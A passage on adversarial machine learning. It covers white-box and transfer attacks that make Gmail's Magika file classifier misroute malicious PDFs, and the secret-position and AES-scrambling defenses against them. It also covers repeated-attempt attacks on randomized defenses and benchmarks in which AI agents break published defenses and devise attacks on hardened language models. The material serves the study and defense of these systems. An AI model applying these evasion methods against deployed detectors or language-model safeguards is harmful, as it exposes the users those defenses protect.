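*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* examines a defense that relies on keeping the preprocessing private. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. An attacker who makes Magika misidentify a PDF can get it sent to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs.

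Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the same model weights that Gmail used, so the researchers could run a white-box attack. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files, and the files stayed valid. The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail after removing its file extension.

They then tested what Google could gain by running a private version. Simply retraining the model from a different random start reduced the attack's success rate with ten changed bytes from 90% to 35%. Reading the three segments from slightly different, secret positions made attacks transfer much less well from a single substitute model.

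The attacker responded by training many substitutes, each reading from randomly chosen positions, and looking for changes that fooled all of them. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who first sent specially constructed files to infer the likely positions needed fewer substitutes. The attack still took more work than an ordinary transfer attack.

Choosing secret positions takes the defender almost no effort, while training thousands of models is expensive for the attacker. But the attacker has to train them only once and can reuse them on any number of files. Moving the segments again would probably not help much if the new positions were within the range the substitute models already covered.

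The researchers therefore proposed a transformation with far more possible settings. It divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard cipher, using a secret key. Magika then learns to classify the scrambled bytes. The extra step takes less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who had trained 512 models with other keys and could change 50 bytes fooled the defended model only about 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defense in Gmail.

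This is the closest of these defenses to cryptography, but it doesn't have the security of AES. With the full cipher, changing a single bit would completely scramble the block, and the model could no longer learn from it. More rounds lowered accuracy considerably, so Google uses only one. The test was also easier in one respect than the test of secret positions, because the attacker had 512 substitutes instead of up to 4,096.

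The researchers acknowledge that the defense can fail against an attacker who has full access to the system, sends very many queries or changes many more bytes. Changing more bytes may not be hard, because most common binary formats have room for over 1,000 bytes of changes near the start of the file. The researchers want to make attacks hard enough that Magika is no longer the weakest part of the system, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples.

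Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 one that dismissed a tenfold slowdown, but the two positions are compatible. The 2018 paper is about attackers who have the whole defense and only need more computing time. The Gmail defense uses a secret key, which more computing time doesn't directly reveal.

### Attackers who keep trying

Randomness can make an attack easier when the attacker is allowed to repeat it. If a random defense misclassifies an image in 5% of runs, like the purifier in the earlier example, the chance of at least one mistake is 40% after 10 attempts and 95% after 60. The attacker only needs a way to tell whether an attempt worked, not gradients or scores.

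Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. They compare a random defense with a version that uses the same random values every time. Given 100 images like the one above, the fixed version would classify about 95 correctly however often the attacker submitted them. The random version would get only about five right on all 60 attempts.

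They measured the effect on randomized smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. The random version was less robust than the fixed one at every number of copies per vote, including the 100 used in the original work.

Voting over more copies helps with images that the classifier rarely gets wrong. If it misclassifies 5% of an image's copies, a majority vote over 101 copies will practically never be wrong. But an attacker can look for an image for which the classifier gets 45% of the copies wrong. The vote is then wrong about 16% of the time, and 20 attempts give the attacker a 97% chance of at least one success.

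The comparison between random and fixed defenses applies only if the attacker submits exactly the same image each time. An attacker who alters the image slightly between attempts gets new chances against the fixed version too. Fixing the random values also lets a white-box attacker know them and invalidates the certificate that randomized smoothing provides.

Lucas and colleagues argue that defenders would lose little by giving up the randomness. Under PGD, the random and fixed versions of smoothing were about equally robust once each vote used five or more copies. For an energy-based purifier, the two versions gave nearly identical results. DiffPure had 88% robust accuracy with random noise, 67% with the same noise every time and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising.

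The DiffPure result is doubtful because the attack was weak. Later attacks with exact gradients cut the random version's accuracy to less than half of that 88%, and accuracy fell to about 24% when the attacker knew the noise. Under a better attack, fixing the noise may lower accuracy much more than Lucas and colleagues measured.

Their other argument is about the work of evaluating a defense, which the defender has to do too. If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, an evaluator can check a small part of the space around an image exhaustively. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six directions, lay a grid over them and classify every point on it. A grid with three directions and 21 positions along each has at most 9,261 points.

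They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, which makes a network's output jump. The grid found adversarial examples for 95% of the images known to have one in the region searched, while a single run of PGD in the same region found them for 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap on the defended network shows that the defense was making adversarial examples harder to find by following the gradient, and an evaluator can see this without designing a new attack.

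Persistence also helps an attacker only if the system allows repeated failures. If an account is blocked after ten rejected attempts, an image that succeeds on 5% of attempts has only about a 40% chance of getting through before the block. With a content filter that anyone can query for free, the attacker can keep trying.

### How much expert work an attack takes

Designing an adaptive attack has traditionally required specialists, and there are few incentives to do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues observe in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defense publishable, so papers tend to break eight or more at once. A defense may therefore remain unbroken because nobody has seriously attacked it.

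One benchmark tests whether AI agents can break defenses against adversarial examples. It contains implementations of 51 published defenses of all kinds, including input transformations, and 24 simplified defenses from a course on evaluating robustness. The agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions of the images within the perturbation budget. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. Most human attackers aim for a larger reduction.

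In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on the published defenses used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded on 11 of the 51. It worked in four stages, and the number of defenses it got through fell at each one:

- It ran the defended classifier correctly for 31.
- It obtained a gradient for 22.
- It made a one-step attack work for 13.
- It made PGD work for 11.

Many of the failures came from features typical of transformation defenses. Complicated changes to the input were hard to rewrite in a form the attack could use. With some randomized defenses, the agent had a correct version but didn't realize it, because the outputs never matched exactly. Non-differentiable steps caused almost all the failures at the second stage. In one case, the agent wrote its own replacement gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When a gradient existed but didn't point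 in a useful direction, the agent never found a fix.

The models also failed to break any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. These failures had nothing to do with security, and the old code offers little protection because a person could rewrite it.

An attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, and took 20 to 45 minutes on a computer with one GPU. At those prices, someone could run an agent on every new defense as it appeared, even if only one attempt in five succeeded.

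The success rate also rose quickly. In the conference version, published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses. Several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so agents can probably break more defenses now.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents also devised new algorithms for attacking language models. One succeeded every time against a hardened model, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method. The paper argues that developers should test any new defense against at least this kind of automated search.
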